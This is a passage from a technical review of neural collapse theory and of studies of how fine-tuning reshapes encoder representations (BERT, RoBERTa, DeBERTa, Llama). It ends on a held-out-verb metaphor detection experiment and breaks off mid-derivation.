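Galanti and colleagues aimed in 2021 to show that the shrinking spread carries over to new data. They measured it with CDNV (V below), the spread within two classes relative to the squared distance between their means.

Their Proposition 1 concerns new samples from the training classes. It assumes that the training data contain m independent examples of each class. Then, with high probability,

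V(new samples) ≤ (V(training samples) + B)(1 + A)².

A and B reflect how far averages over the training examples can differ from the true averages, relative to the distance between the class means. For networks with bounded weights, both typically shrink as 1/√m. So if V is small in training, it will also be small on new samples, as long as each class has enough examples and the means stay well apart.

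Proposition 2 concerns classes that were absent from training, and its proof treats each whole class as a single data point. It makes three main assumptions:

- The training classes and the new classes are random draws from the same population of classes.
- Training selects the encoder from a fixed, finite set of candidates.
- In every candidate, some minimum distance separates the means of any two classes in the population.

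The expected V for two new classes is then at most the average V for pairs of training classes, plus terms that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√l, where l is the number of training classes. Adding more examples of the same classes does not reduce these terms.

The extra terms can be large. In one illustration, Galanti and colleagues assume that the class means are spread evenly through a p-dimensional cube, which makes the terms at least of the order of √(p/l), where l is the number of training classes. Their experiments used vectors of 256 numbers and at most 60 training classes, which gives about 2 before any constants, far too large to guarantee accurate classification.

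### How small V has to be

To connect V with accuracy, Galanti and colleagues bound the expected error of the nearest-centroid rule by

16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n),

where k is the number of classes (not of neighbours, as before) and n is the number of labelled examples used to compute each centroid. With two labels, the bound is 16V(1 + 1/n), and random guessing has an error of 1/2. The bound therefore beats chance only if V is below 1/(32(1 + 1/n)). This threshold is 0.016 for one example per label and 0.026 for five, and it never exceeds 1/32, or about 0.03.

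Few real clusters are that tight. In the earlier worked example, a single badly placed held-out point pushed V over the limit.

The rule can still work when V is above the threshold. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2022) gives an example with two classes spread evenly around two circles of radius R/2, whose centres are 2R apart. V is then 1/16, twice the threshold, yet the nearest-centroid rule never makes a mistake. The earlier toy example with 768 numbers, where V was about 192, is a more extreme case.

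If the spread is the same in every direction, the factor (1 + 1/n) can be replaced by (1/p + 1/n), which loosens the bound further. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 examples per label, the threshold for V rises from 0.03 to about 13.6. Encoders such as RoBERTa are far from having equal spread, because a few dimensions dominate.

### Experiments with new image classes

The 2021 experiments used image classifiers trained from scratch, not pretrained text encoders. Galanti and colleagues trained them on 5 to 60 classes, froze everything below the head, and measured V on new images from the training classes and on images from new classes. They also drew 100 random tasks with five new classes each and fitted a new linear head on one or five images per class.

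V fell during training, both on the training images and on new images from the same classes. Training on more classes resulted in a larger V on those classes but a smaller V and higher accuracy on new classes. V remained much larger for new classes than for training classes, except on a set of handwritten characters. Even so, with five images per class, the new heads reached 72.0% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, where guessing would give 20%.

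Two of the datasets, CIFAR-FS and FC-100, allow a rough check on the assumption that all classes come from one population. Both divide the same 100 classes of small images into training and test classes. CIFAR-FS splits them at random, while FC-100 keeps related classes together, so its test classes belong to different broad groups from its training classes. Accuracy with five images per class was 81.5% on CIFAR-FS and 57.2% on FC-100. Some of the gap arises because the 20 test classes in FC-100 come from only four groups and are harder to tell apart. The rest probably arises because FC-100's training and test classes don't come from the same population.

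Galanti and colleagues (2022) concede that the assumptions behind Proposition 2 may be hard to justify. If the population of classes is infinite and vectors have a maximum length, some class means must lie arbitrarily close together, so there is no minimum distance between them. The expected V can then be infinite even for an encoder that supports accurate classification.

They therefore stopped trying to bound V for new classes and bounded the error of the nearest-centroid rule directly. The new bound contains the average V on the training data and terms of order n²/√m + 1/√l, multiplied by a measure of the network's complexity. They describe the result as a "proof of concept" and expect it to be loose in practice. With the constants in their proof, the bound for two new classes can't fall below 1/2 until there are more than 200 million training classes.

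### The argument that it does not

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, object that much of the literature does not say whether collapse refers to training data or new data. They define three versions, all of which describe what happens as training continues forever on a fixed training set:

- Train collapse means that every training vector converges to a single point for its class.
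- Weak test collapse means that every new input converges to one of those k points, though perhaps the wrong one.
- Strong test collapse means that every new input converges to the right point, the one for its most probable label.

Both test versions must hold for training sets of every size. Strong test collapse is therefore impossible in practice, because it would let someone recover the best possible classifier from a network trained on ten examples. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, because one could extend any trained classifier with layers that replace each vector with a code for the predicted label. But an ordinary network is unlikely to map a continuous range of inputs to k exact points.

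Hui and colleagues trained several kinds of network on five image datasets until the networks made no mistakes on the training images and the loss was close to zero. The ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class means became very small on the training images in many but not all cases, and it never became negligible on the test images.

They also varied the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000 for one network on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. With more images, the spread at the end of training was smaller on test data and larger on training data. They stopped training at a fixed loss, so the training spread might have vanished in every case with longer training.

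They also argue that complete collapse would make the vectors useless for finer distinctions. Suppose a network learns to separate animals from objects, using images of five kinds of each. If it maps every image to one of two points, a classifier that uses those points to identify the kind can give at most two different answers. If the ten kinds are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

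Milder collapse also seems to do some harm. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of object, saved copies at several stages, and fine-tuned each copy to recognise all eight kinds. The copies with tighter training clusters reached lower accuracy. A similar experiment with odd and even digits gave the same result.

This is a good reason not to reuse a collapsed encoder for a different task, such as telling verbs apart. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that label clusters extend to held-out verbs, because those verbs have the same labels as the training verbs. An encoder that put every metaphorical use at one point and every literal use at another would no longer distinguish verbs, but it would still separate the two labels.

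### Smaller spread or no spread

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Galanti and colleagues argue that the spread on new data decreases, and is smaller with more examples and more classes. Hui and colleagues require that spread to vanish while the training set stays fixed. Both can be right if the spread levels off above zero and a larger training set lowers that level.

Kothapalli compared the published figures and found much the same pattern on both sides. In the Mini-ImageNet experiment by Galanti and colleagues, V was about ten times larger on test data than on training data. Hui and colleagues counted the spread on test data as a failure to collapse, but Kothapalli noticed that it was about as large as the training spread of a bigger network on ImageNet. Nobody has set a threshold below which a spread counts as collapse, so the same value can support either conclusion.

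Tight clustering on training data does not seem to predict tight clustering on new data. When Hui and colleagues added training images, and when Galanti and colleagues added training classes, the clusters became looser on the training data and tighter on the new data. Kothapalli also cites experiments in which networks that collapsed on their training data still differed in test accuracy, depending on the optimisation method. A very low V for exposed verbs is therefore poor evidence of how tightly held-out verbs will cluster.

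Training geometry may still help to predict other behaviour. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call neural collapse "contested" as an explanation and use it only to describe image classifiers. They used eight measurements on the training data to predict which methods would best detect unfamiliar images. On a different type of network, the gap between the predictor's choices and the best available method was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single method. However, detecting that an input is unfamiliar is a different task from placing it in the right cluster.

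### From new classes to held-out items

Neither proposition covers held-out verbs. Proposition 2 is about new labels, but sentences with held-out verbs have the same two labels as sentences with exposed verbs. Proposition 1 is about familiar labels but assumes the examples are independent, and fifty metaphorical sentences with "absorb" are not fifty independent draws from all metaphorical sentences.

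A standard result about averages shows why this matters. Suppose someone draws l verbs at random, collects m metaphorical uses of each, and averages all the vectors to estimate the centroid for metaphor across all verbs. If the encoder is fixed, the expected squared error of that estimate is

τ²/l + σ²/(lm),

where τ² is the variance between the verbs' own means and σ² is the variance among uses of one verb. More uses per verb reduce only the second term. If both variances are 1, a thousand sentences with 10 verbs give an error of 0.101, and a thousand sentences with 100 verbs give 0.011.

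Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the centroids, so this formula does not fully describe it. But the proof of Proposition 2 suggests a similar conclusion. It treats classes as data points, and one could treat verbs the same way. If verbs are independent draws from a population, the number of distinct verbs, rather than the number of sentences, should limit how well the clusters extend to new verbs. The 2022 bound has a similar limit, since its 1/√l term remains however many examples each class has.

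This is only an analogy. Training pushes the classes in Proposition 2 apart, but it pulls different verbs with the same label together. A verb also usually has uses with both labels. A proof for verbs would have to define the spread differently and state what makes a new verb similar enough to those in training.

The analogy could overstate or understate how many labelled verbs are needed. The held-out verbs appeared many times in RoBERTa's pretraining data, and the model may already place "devour" near "absorb", in which case a few labelled verbs might be enough. But verbs are related to one another, so a hundred exposed verbs that form ten groups of near-synonyms may help little more than ten independent ones. If the held-out verbs differ systematically from the exposed ones, for example because they are much more frequent, adding more verbs like the exposed ones may not help much.

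The same reasoning applies to the test data, where it follows from standard statistics. If neighbourhood purity varies between held-out verbs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 30 verbs has a standard error of at least 0.2/√30, or about 0.04, however many test sentences each verb has. Treating every sentence as independent would make the result look far more precise than it is.

### Tight clusters can be wrong

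An encoder could form perfectly tight clusters on new data and still put inputs in the wrong ones. Hui and colleagues point out that a network could satisfy weak test collapse while making random decisions. For held-out verbs, a more likely failure is that the encoder puts every use of "devour" in the literal cluster because it places the verb near "eat" and "chew".

The true labels have to enter the measurement for such errors to show up. Suppose all held-out uses fall on exactly two points, the two labels are equally common, and a share e of each label's uses lands on the wrong point. The distance from each use to the nearest cluster centre is zero, so the clusters look perfect. Calculated with the true labels, however,

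V = e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)².

With 20% of the uses misplaced, V is 0.44. With 5% misplaced, it is 0.059, still about twice the 0.03 threshold. V falls below the threshold only when fewer than about 3% are misplaced. A plot or clustering algorithm that ignores the labels would make the clusters look equally good in all three cases.

### Spread that affects the decision

Newer work bounds the error on new data without requiring complete collapse. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, start from the spread on new data itself. With two labels and a head whose cut-off is at zero, their bound on the error for one label is

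1 / (1 + a²/s²).

Here, a is the distance from the label's mean to the head's boundary, if the mean is on the correct side, and s² is the variance of new vectors around that mean. The bound is better than chance when s² is smaller than a². It holds for any fixed encoder, including a text encoder, but s² includes variance in every direction. In the toy example, a is 1 and s² is 767, so the bound is 0.999 even though the head never makes a mistake.

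Sakamoto and Sato also bound the gap between the spread on training data and the spread on new data, for standard feed-forward networks. Like Proposition 1, their bound assumes independent samples, so sentences that share a verb would again count for too much. According to a further theorem, the training vectors may collapse long after the network has fitted the training labels, depending on the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Fine-tuning a text encoder usually takes only a few passes through the data, so it may well stop before much collapse has occurred.

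Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, count only the spread that can change a decision. The nearest-centroid rule makes a mistake when a vector strays more than halfway from its own class mean towards the other one. They therefore define directional CDNV, written D here, as the variance of a class along the line between the two means, divided by the squared distance between them. If the centroids are known exactly, a standard inequality for a variable with a given variance yields

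error ≤ 4D / (1 + 4D) ≤ 4D.

The first bound is below 1/2 whenever D is below 1/4. Luthra and colleagues show that no bound that uses only the variance can replace the 4 with a smaller constant. Computing the centroids from a limited number of examples adds terms that do depend on the spread in all directions. In the toy example, D is zero.

They tested the idea on image encoders trained without labels. During training, D fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.12, while ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and sometimes rose for a while. On tasks with two randomly chosen classes, the full bound, unlike an earlier directional bound, dropped below 0.5 with a moderate number of labelled examples, which guarantees better-than-chance accuracy.

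Those encoders had no label head, but there is reason to expect directional collapse in fine-tuned encoders too. The output of a head with two labels depends on only one direction in the representation, so the gradient moves each representation only along that direction. Spread in other directions can shrink only as a side effect, for example of weight decay or of changes to weights that all inputs share.

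The original measure of neural collapse, as Kothapalli defines it, compares the spread within classes with the spread between class means, but only in directions in which the means differ. With only two labels, the means differ in a single direction, so this measure is also directional. Vectors that show strong collapse on it may therefore be tightly grouped along that line and widely scattered in the other 767 dimensions.

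### Why language models keep their spread

Abrahao argues that language models cannot collapse completely, because they need the spread within each class to store context. The study covers 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. These models predict the next token from the preceding text, so the classes are next tokens, which Abrahao grouped into broader categories.

In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance in the vectors came from differences between contexts with the same next token, and 4–12% came from differences between the broad categories. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the shares were 69% and 28%. CDNV between categories ranged from about 2.5 to 10, well above the 0.03 at which the two-label error bound becomes informative.

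Abrahao also proves a minimum spread for a category with two words:

spread ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R².

In this formula, q is the average probability of the first word, given that the next word is one of the two. I is how much information the context provides about which of them comes next, and R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between their output weights. If the context helps the model choose, I is above zero, so the vectors cannot all be identical. Abrahao checked a directional version of the inequality on 286 word pairs and it held for all of them, although the typical spread was 21 times the minimum. The result is still a conjecture for larger categories.

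BERT and RoBERTa also learn to predict words from context, so a similar minimum probably applies to them before fine-tuning, though Abrahao did not test such encoders. When they are fine-tuned on literal and metaphorical labels, however, the head has nothing to predict beyond the label, so I is zero and the minimum disappears. The theorem therefore allows complete collapse in a fine-tuned encoder. But the encoder starts with much spread due to context, and brief fine-tuning puts little pressure on it to remove the part that the head does not use.

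## Comparisons of encoders before and after fine-tuning

In theory, label clusters can extend to new data, but the theory does not predict how often they do. Researchers can test this by passing the same inputs through an encoder before and after fine-tuning and comparing the vectors. Any difference comes from the change in the weights. The classic comparisons date from 2020 to 2022 and use BERT and closely related models.

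### Wider gaps and fewer clusters

In their DirectProbe paper, Zhou and Srikumar compared the last layer of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on five tasks. For each task they measured the smallest gap between any two differently labelled clusters of training vectors. They also trained many classifiers on the vectors and recorded the best accuracy on test data.

| Task | Smallest gap, before → after | Best accuracy (%), before → after |
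|---|---|---|
| Relation between two nouns | 0.421 → 4.734 | 86.85 → 90.03 |
| Preposition function | 0.333 → 2.686 | 86.13 → 88.40 |
| Preposition role | 0.778 → 4.231 | 77.51 → 81.62 |
| Grammatical dependency | 0.345 → 1.075 | 91.52 → 94.82 |
| Part of speech | 0.301 → 0.770 | 93.59 → 95.95 |

Accuracy and the smallest gap between clusters both rose on every task, but the tasks whose gap grew the most did not gain the most accuracy. For preposition function, the gap grew eightfold and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. For grammatical dependencies, the gap only tripled and accuracy rose by 3.3 points. The smallest gap depends only on the two closest clusters, so a few odd training examples can determine it.

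Zhou and Srikumar's follow-up, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), covers five sizes of BERT. The smallest, BERT-tiny, has two layers and represents each word as a vector of 128 numbers. Before fine-tuning, DirectProbe needed 3,936 clusters to separate BERT-tiny's training vectors by part of speech, a task with 17 labels. After fine-tuning, it needed 20. The task has far too many training points for them to separate this way by chance in 128 dimensions, so fine-tuning sorted the training words by label.

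But accuracy on the test words rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. For preposition function, BERT-tiny's clusters fell from 402 to 40, exactly one per label, while accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.4%, or about one more correct answer among 457 test examples. In a third task, sorting questions into 50 types, the clusters fell from 399 to 51 and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 84.0%. So when fine-tuning groups the training data into far fewer clusters, accuracy on new examples can improve a lot or barely at all.

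Before BERT-base was fine-tuned, flat boundaries could already separate the labels in four of the five tasks. Zhou and Srikumar measured each label's distance to the nearest other label throughout fine-tuning. All these distances had grown by the end, though a few shrank along the way. They find this surprising because the labels were already separable. But the usual training loss never quite reaches zero. It keeps falling as the scores for right and wrong labels move apart, and increasing the distances between labels is one way to separate those scores.

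### Could the vectors simply be longer?

Longer vectors would widen every gap without changing how the points are arranged, and the table doesn't include a typical distance to correct for this.

In the follow-up, which has better evidence, Zhou and Srikumar traced the centroids of the three closest part-of-speech labels in BERT-base's last layer. The centroids started near one another and then moved apart in different directions. Stretching a space from its origin also moves each point in its own direction, but BERT's vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, so stretching alone would move neighbouring centroids almost in parallel. This suggests that fine-tuning did more than stretch the space, but the evidence is only suggestive because the paths appear in a two-dimensional projection.

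A comparison of all the distances between labels is more convincing. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance between every pair of labels before and after fine-tuning, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of distances. If fine-tuning had only stretched all the distances equally, the correlation would be exactly 1. It fell in the higher layers but stayed above 0.5. They conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the relative positions of the labels, which is a generous reading, because at a correlation of 0.5 the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

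BERT's design also makes uniform growth of the vectors unlikely. Each layer ends by scaling the vector to a standard length and then multiplying each of its numbers by a learned factor. Brief fine-tuning normally changes those factors only slightly, so it could hardly make every vector eleven times longer, as it would have to if uniform growth explained the increase in the noun-relation gap.

The whole cloud of vectors may also spread out within its cone, so that distances inside each label grow along with the gaps between labels. Zhou and Srikumar did not analyse the structure inside clusters, so their figures do not show whether the clusters became tighter relative to the gaps. Measuring CDNV or neighbourhood purity would show whether they did.

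### Training and test geometry drift apart

The follow-up also reports that fine-tuning made the arrangement of labels in the test data less like their arrangement in the training data, so fine-tuning did more than make the clusters cleaner.

To measure this, Zhou and Srikumar ran DirectProbe on the training data and the test data separately. For each set, they listed the gap between every pair of labels, which gives 136 numbers for 17 labels and 780 for 40. The similarity score is the correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means that the gaps in the test data increase in proportion to those in the training data. The score can be computed only when each label forms a single cluster.

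| Task | BERT-small, similarity | BERT-small, accuracy (%) | BERT-base, similarity | BERT-base, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.96 → 0.72 | 94.26 → 95.43 | 0.97 → 0.70 | 93.39 → 95.68 |
| Grammatical dependency | 0.93 → 0.78 | 92.93 → 94.48 | 0.92 → 0.76 | 89.39 → 94.76 |
| Preposition function | 0.82 → 0.44 | 86.26 → 85.08 | 0.84 → 0.57 | 87.75 → 89.58 |
| Preposition role | 0.84 → 0.54 | 74.22 → 74.57 | 0.82 → 0.52 | 74.49 → 81.14 |

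(The paper's main text gives 94.43 instead of 95.43 for BERT-small on parts of speech.)

Similarity fell in all 16 combinations of encoder and task that have a score both before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy fell in only one of the 25 combinations Zhou and Srikumar tested, preposition function with BERT-small, which also ended with the lowest similarity, 0.44. This is weak evidence that low similarity reduces accuracy, because the drop amounts to about five of 457 test examples, and accuracy rose by 6.7 points for BERT-base on preposition role, which had the second-lowest similarity, 0.52. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that limiting the divergence might protect accuracy, but they acknowledge that a single case is not enough evidence.

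The score can fall for harmless reasons. Neural collapse, for example, would make all the training gaps equal, leaving no variation from which to calculate a correlation. If each test gap equals the training gap plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation is 0.97 when the training gaps have a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning reduces that to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.71, although the test data match the training data as closely as before. This drop is almost identical to the one for part-of-speech tags, but the paper does not report how much the gaps varied, so this explanation is only a guess.

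A less favorable explanation is that fine-tuning pushes misclassified test examples deep into the wrong region. The preposition test set has only about ten examples per label, so one badly misplaced example can stretch a label's convex hull until it nearly touches another. The test set's small size can't be the full explanation, because the same 457 examples gave scores above 0.8 before fine-tuning.

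Results for the encoder DeBERTa fit this second explanation. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) includes two runs that fine-tuned DeBERTa on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Both ended with perfect accuracy on the training data and about 82% on held-out data. The average held-out loss was about 1.1, whereas a model that always gave "yes" and "no" equal probability would score 0.69. A model that is right 82% of the time can only have a loss above 0.69 if it is very confident in many of its wrong answers. The loss measures the head's output rather than distances, but a confident wrong answer generally means that the item's vector is far on the wrong side of the boundary.

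The similarity score compares the internal layout of two sets of points, so it does not measure whether test examples land in the right training clusters. Every test cluster could shift to the wrong place without lowering the score if their layout stayed the same. The score could also fall while every test example stayed on the correct side of every boundary. Assigning each test vector to its nearest training cluster would be a more direct check.

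### Tuning on one task and measuring another

If wider gaps between labels help classification, then fine-tuning on one task should lower accuracy on another task when it narrows the gaps between that other task's labels. Zhou and Srikumar tested this by fine-tuning BERT-base on three tasks and measuring the gaps between the 40 preposition-function labels each time. They then trained new classifiers for preposition function on the frozen vectors.

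| Fine-tuned on | Labels whose nearest rival moved away / closer | Average change in distance | Accuracy on preposition function (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | 40 / 0 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role | 27 / 13 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | 0 / 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same tag, so training on it encourages similar representations for them. After fine-tuning on this task, the distances between preposition functions shrank for all 40 labels, and accuracy fell by 4.5 points, or about 21 test examples. The smaller distances are also evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only lengthens every vector, which would have increased these distances too.

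The benefit from the related task is much less certain. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points, which is only three or four test examples, and the gaps narrowed for a third of the labels. Fine-tuning did rearrange the vectors with respect to labels it never used. This is unsurprising because the weights are shared, but the rearrangement could help or harm. The experiment is also weak evidence about new words, because the two preposition tasks label the same kind of words in the same corpus. An encoder could reuse what it learned from the role labels of "over" when labeling the function of "over".

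### Clusters found without using the labels

DirectProbe uses the labels to build its clusters. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) instead clustered vectors without labels, then checked whether the clusters matched the labels. They studied BERT, XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa) and ALBERT (which uses the same weights in every layer). For each layer, they sorted the vectors of individual words in their sentences into 600 clusters.

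One of the tasks was to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from positive sentences, and defined negative clusters the same way. Before fine-tuning, they found neither kind in any layer. Afterwards, many clusters in the top layers were positive or negative, and in ALBERT such clusters appeared from the third layer up. Clusters that matched parts of speech fell from 17.6% to 11.2% of all clusters in BERT. When they fine-tuned BERT on parts of speech instead, these clusters rose from at most 23% of a layer to about 84%.

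Hate-speech detection gave results like those for sentiment, but entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, produced no label-aligned clusters. Durrani and colleagues suggest that single words often indicate sentiment or hate speech, whereas entailment depends on how two sentences relate. Metaphor probably falls in between, since "absorbed" is metaphorical only when combined with a phrase such as "the cost". Label clusters for sentiment words therefore may not predict how verbs cluster.

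All these clusters come from the training data, so they may reflect memorised words. Durrani and colleagues found some support for this by adding a single word from a positive or negative cluster to the start of a test sentence. Words from the five most effective clusters for each label reversed BERT's sentiment prediction in 41–45% of trials and ALBERT's in 69–77%. In hate-speech detection, words from toxic clusters changed up to 91.5% of ALBERT's non-toxic predictions to toxic, but words from non-toxic clusters never changed a toxic prediction to non-toxic.

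They conclude that the models rely heavily on trigger words. The hate-speech figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because putting a slur in front of a harmless sentence can make it offensive to a human reader too. The sentiment figures are harder to explain this way. If label structure attaches to particular words, a word without labelled examples may lack it.

### Information that was already there

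Fine-tuning can also make a property easier to read from a vector by moving existing information into that vector. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They fine-tuned each encoder on several tasks, including CoLA, where the encoder judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They then trained linear probes for other properties, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

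They represented each sentence in two ways, by the vector of a special first token, which the head reads during fine-tuning, and by the average of all token vectors. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on CoLA, probes for swapped words improved by an average of 5.4 points in the upper half of the network when they used the first token, but by only 1.7 points when they used the averaged vectors. For BERT, the improvements were 4.7 and 1.5 points. The improved first-token probes did not do significantly better than probes on the averaged vectors of the encoder before fine-tuning, so much of the information was evidently already there, spread over the other tokens.

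Mosbach and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from the others. In RoBERTa's last three layers, the first token's attention spread over more of the sentence after fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned with averaged vectors instead, attention changed much less. This supports the view that fine-tuning had led the first token to collect information from the rest of the sentence.

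Fine-tuning on film-review sentiment lowered RoBERTa's scores for swapped words by 7.2 points with the first token and by 4.9 points with averaged vectors, so pooling does not explain every change. In both cases, linear probes could no longer recover some of the information, though a non-linear probe might still recover it.

The same relocation could happen in the vector of a verb. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the vector of "cost" in "absorbed the cost" already encodes that a cost is abstract, and that fine-tuning adds this information to the vector of "absorbed". The metaphorical uses of "absorb" would then form a new cluster, even though fine-tuning had not created any knowledge about costs. The change in the verb's vector would still be real, and it might extend well to other verbs, since the process of adding information from the object does not depend on the particular verb.

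### Newer and larger models

More recent comparisons use different measures, so they extend the older results but don't strictly replicate them. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa to recognise offensive tweets and examined its vectors for about 3,000 new tweets. They used Mapper, which projects the vectors onto a line and cuts the line into 40 overlapping intervals. It then clusters the vectors within each interval by their distances in the full space, and joins clusters that share a tweet into larger regions.

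Fine-tuning made these regions purer, most clearly for tweets on which the five human annotators largely agreed. Where all five agreed, 82% of the regions had the same true label for at least 90% of their tweets, compared with 31.5% where the annotators split three to two. With the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, the figures are 99.5% and 98%.

The contrast is partly unavoidable. The head computes its predictions from these same vectors, so neighbours mostly receive the same prediction. Because the model was right about only 61.5% of the tweets with split votes, regions that agree on a prediction cannot agree very often on the true label. The clustering step also discarded 20–27% of the vectors as noise under two of the six projections, which probably makes the remaining regions look purer than they would otherwise. Near-perfect agreement on predictions is not universal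 either, since only 54–69% of regions in BERT-base reached the 90% mark. But the result does support the suspicion about DeBERTa, because it shows that new inputs can fall into a clear region that belongs to the wrong label.

Rair and colleagues also found that each label occupied several separate regions, while DirectProbe usually found one cluster per label. Both findings can be true because separate groups can lie on the same side of a flat boundary.

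In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) used much newer encoders, two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding. They fine-tuned both to recognise which of 28 Reddit communities a post came from, then discarded the classification head. For the 17 communities that concern mental health, they compared the distances between centroids with a table of shared symptoms not used in training. After fine-tuning, the rank correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.71 in the smaller model and from 0.63 to 0.76 in the larger one. They used cosine distance, so longer vectors cannot explain the increase.

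Shared topics explain some of the match. After Zhu and colleagues controlled for topic, the correlation across all 28 communities in the smaller model was 0.42 before fine-tuning and 0.47 after. They did not compare posts used in fine-tuning with new ones, and every community was in the training data.

Decoder models, which generate text one token at a time, provide a cleaner test on new inputs. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on multiple-choice questions and clustered the vectors for 9,181 test questions. They then compared the clusters with the answer letters A to D using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). An ARI of 0 means two groupings match only as well as chance, and 1 means they match perfectly. In the later layers of the fine-tuned models, the ARI reached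 about 0.25 for Llama 3 8B, 0.45 for Llama 3 70B and 0.2 for Mistral.

With five worked examples in the prompt and no change to the weights, the two smaller models answered about as accurately as after fine-tuning, but the ARI stayed below 0.05. A model can therefore answer well without forming clusters. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the examples alone raised the ARI to 0.35–0.40, so clusters can also form without fine-tuning.

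Fine-tuning does not always sharpen clusters in language models. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found fewer clusters after fine-tuning, but generally a lower ARI than in the pretrained models. The difference from Doimo and colleagues' results may arise because a model fine-tuned to write good responses is not given a small set of labels for sorting its inputs.

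### New sentences, familiar words

Before-and-after comparisons are good evidence that fine-tuning on a fixed set of labels usually rearranges vectors by label. The accuracy figures and the results of Rair et al. and Doimo et al. indicate that much of this structure extends to new instances. None of these experiments withheld particular words from training.

The problem is clear in the preposition tasks because English has only a few dozen common single-word prepositions. Almost every one in the test data must also occur in the training data, so memorising each preposition's usual label would get many test examples right. The test data for part-of-speech tagging includes some unfamiliar words, but Zhou and Srikumar do not score them separately. The tweets and exam questions are new as wholes, but they consist mostly of words that occurred, or could have occurred, many times in the fine-tuning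 data.

Fine-tuning preserves part of the old layout, which gives some reason to hope that the label clusters extend to words without labels. For example, if "absorb" is labelled and "devour" is not, "devour" may stay near "absorb" as fine-tuning moves "absorb".

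## An experiment that withholds verbs: metaphor detection with RoBERTa

One can test whether unlabelled verbs follow their labelled neighbours by withholding some verbs from fine-tuning and checking where their vectors end up. Kurtyigit and colleagues did this with 30 common English verbs, measuring both the head's predictions and the labels of each vector's neighbours.

### Choosing the verbs

The VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus consists of 117 fragments of British academic writing, news, fiction and conversation. Its annotators marked a word as metaphorical if its meaning in context differed from a more basic or concrete one. The rule covers phrases so common that few readers would notice the metaphor, such as "Inflation has risen". The standard training data contain 17,240 verb instances, 28% of them metaphorical.

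Kurtyigit and colleagues ranked the verbs with at least 20 training instances by how often they are metaphorical. They took ten from the top of the ranking, such as "break" and "lose" (77–92% metaphorical), ten with roughly the opposite proportions, such as "go" and "expect" (8–24%), and ten close to an even split, such as "hold" and "find". They then removed all 2,358 instances of these verbs from the training data, 660 of which were instances of "go". This left 14,882 instances, 26% of them metaphorical. (The paper's count of distinct verbs drops by 27 instead of 30, without explanation, but the number of removed instances equals the total for all 30 verbs.)

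The held-out test set has 20 instances of each withheld verb, 600 in all. The comparison set has ten instances of each of 30 exposed verbs, 300 in all, taken from the standard test data. The exposed verbs were chosen in a similar way to the withheld ones. About half the instances in each set are metaphorical.

During fine-tuning, errors on metaphorical examples counted three times as much as errors on literal ones, to make up for the imbalance in the training data. Kurtyigit and colleagues tested the resulting model on complete sentences, and again with a mask token in place of the verb. They also trained a separate classifier on the verb alone, using the vector that the fine-tuned model looks up for each word piece before processing any context.

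To examine the representations directly, the researchers found the ten training instances closest to each test instance by cosine similarity. They used these neighbours to calculate neighbourhood purity and a k-NN vote.

### An F1 score that a constant answer can match

The paper reports precision (the share of "metaphorical" answers that are right), recall (the share of metaphorical instances found) and F1, which combines the two. Because the number of metaphorical instances is known, these figures also determine the accuracy.

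| Input | F1, exposed | F1, held-out | Accuracy, exposed | Accuracy, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentence | 0.817 | 0.672 | 83% | 72% |
| Sentence with verb masked | 0.746 | 0.681 | 75% | 69.5% |
| Verb alone | 0.689 | 0.551 | 63% | 53.5% |

Kurtyigit and colleagues compare the F1 scores with 0.5, the score for random guessing. But a system can ignore the sentence and still do better than that. Suppose a share b of the instances is metaphorical, and the system answers "metaphorical" at random with probability q. Its precision is b and its recall is q, so

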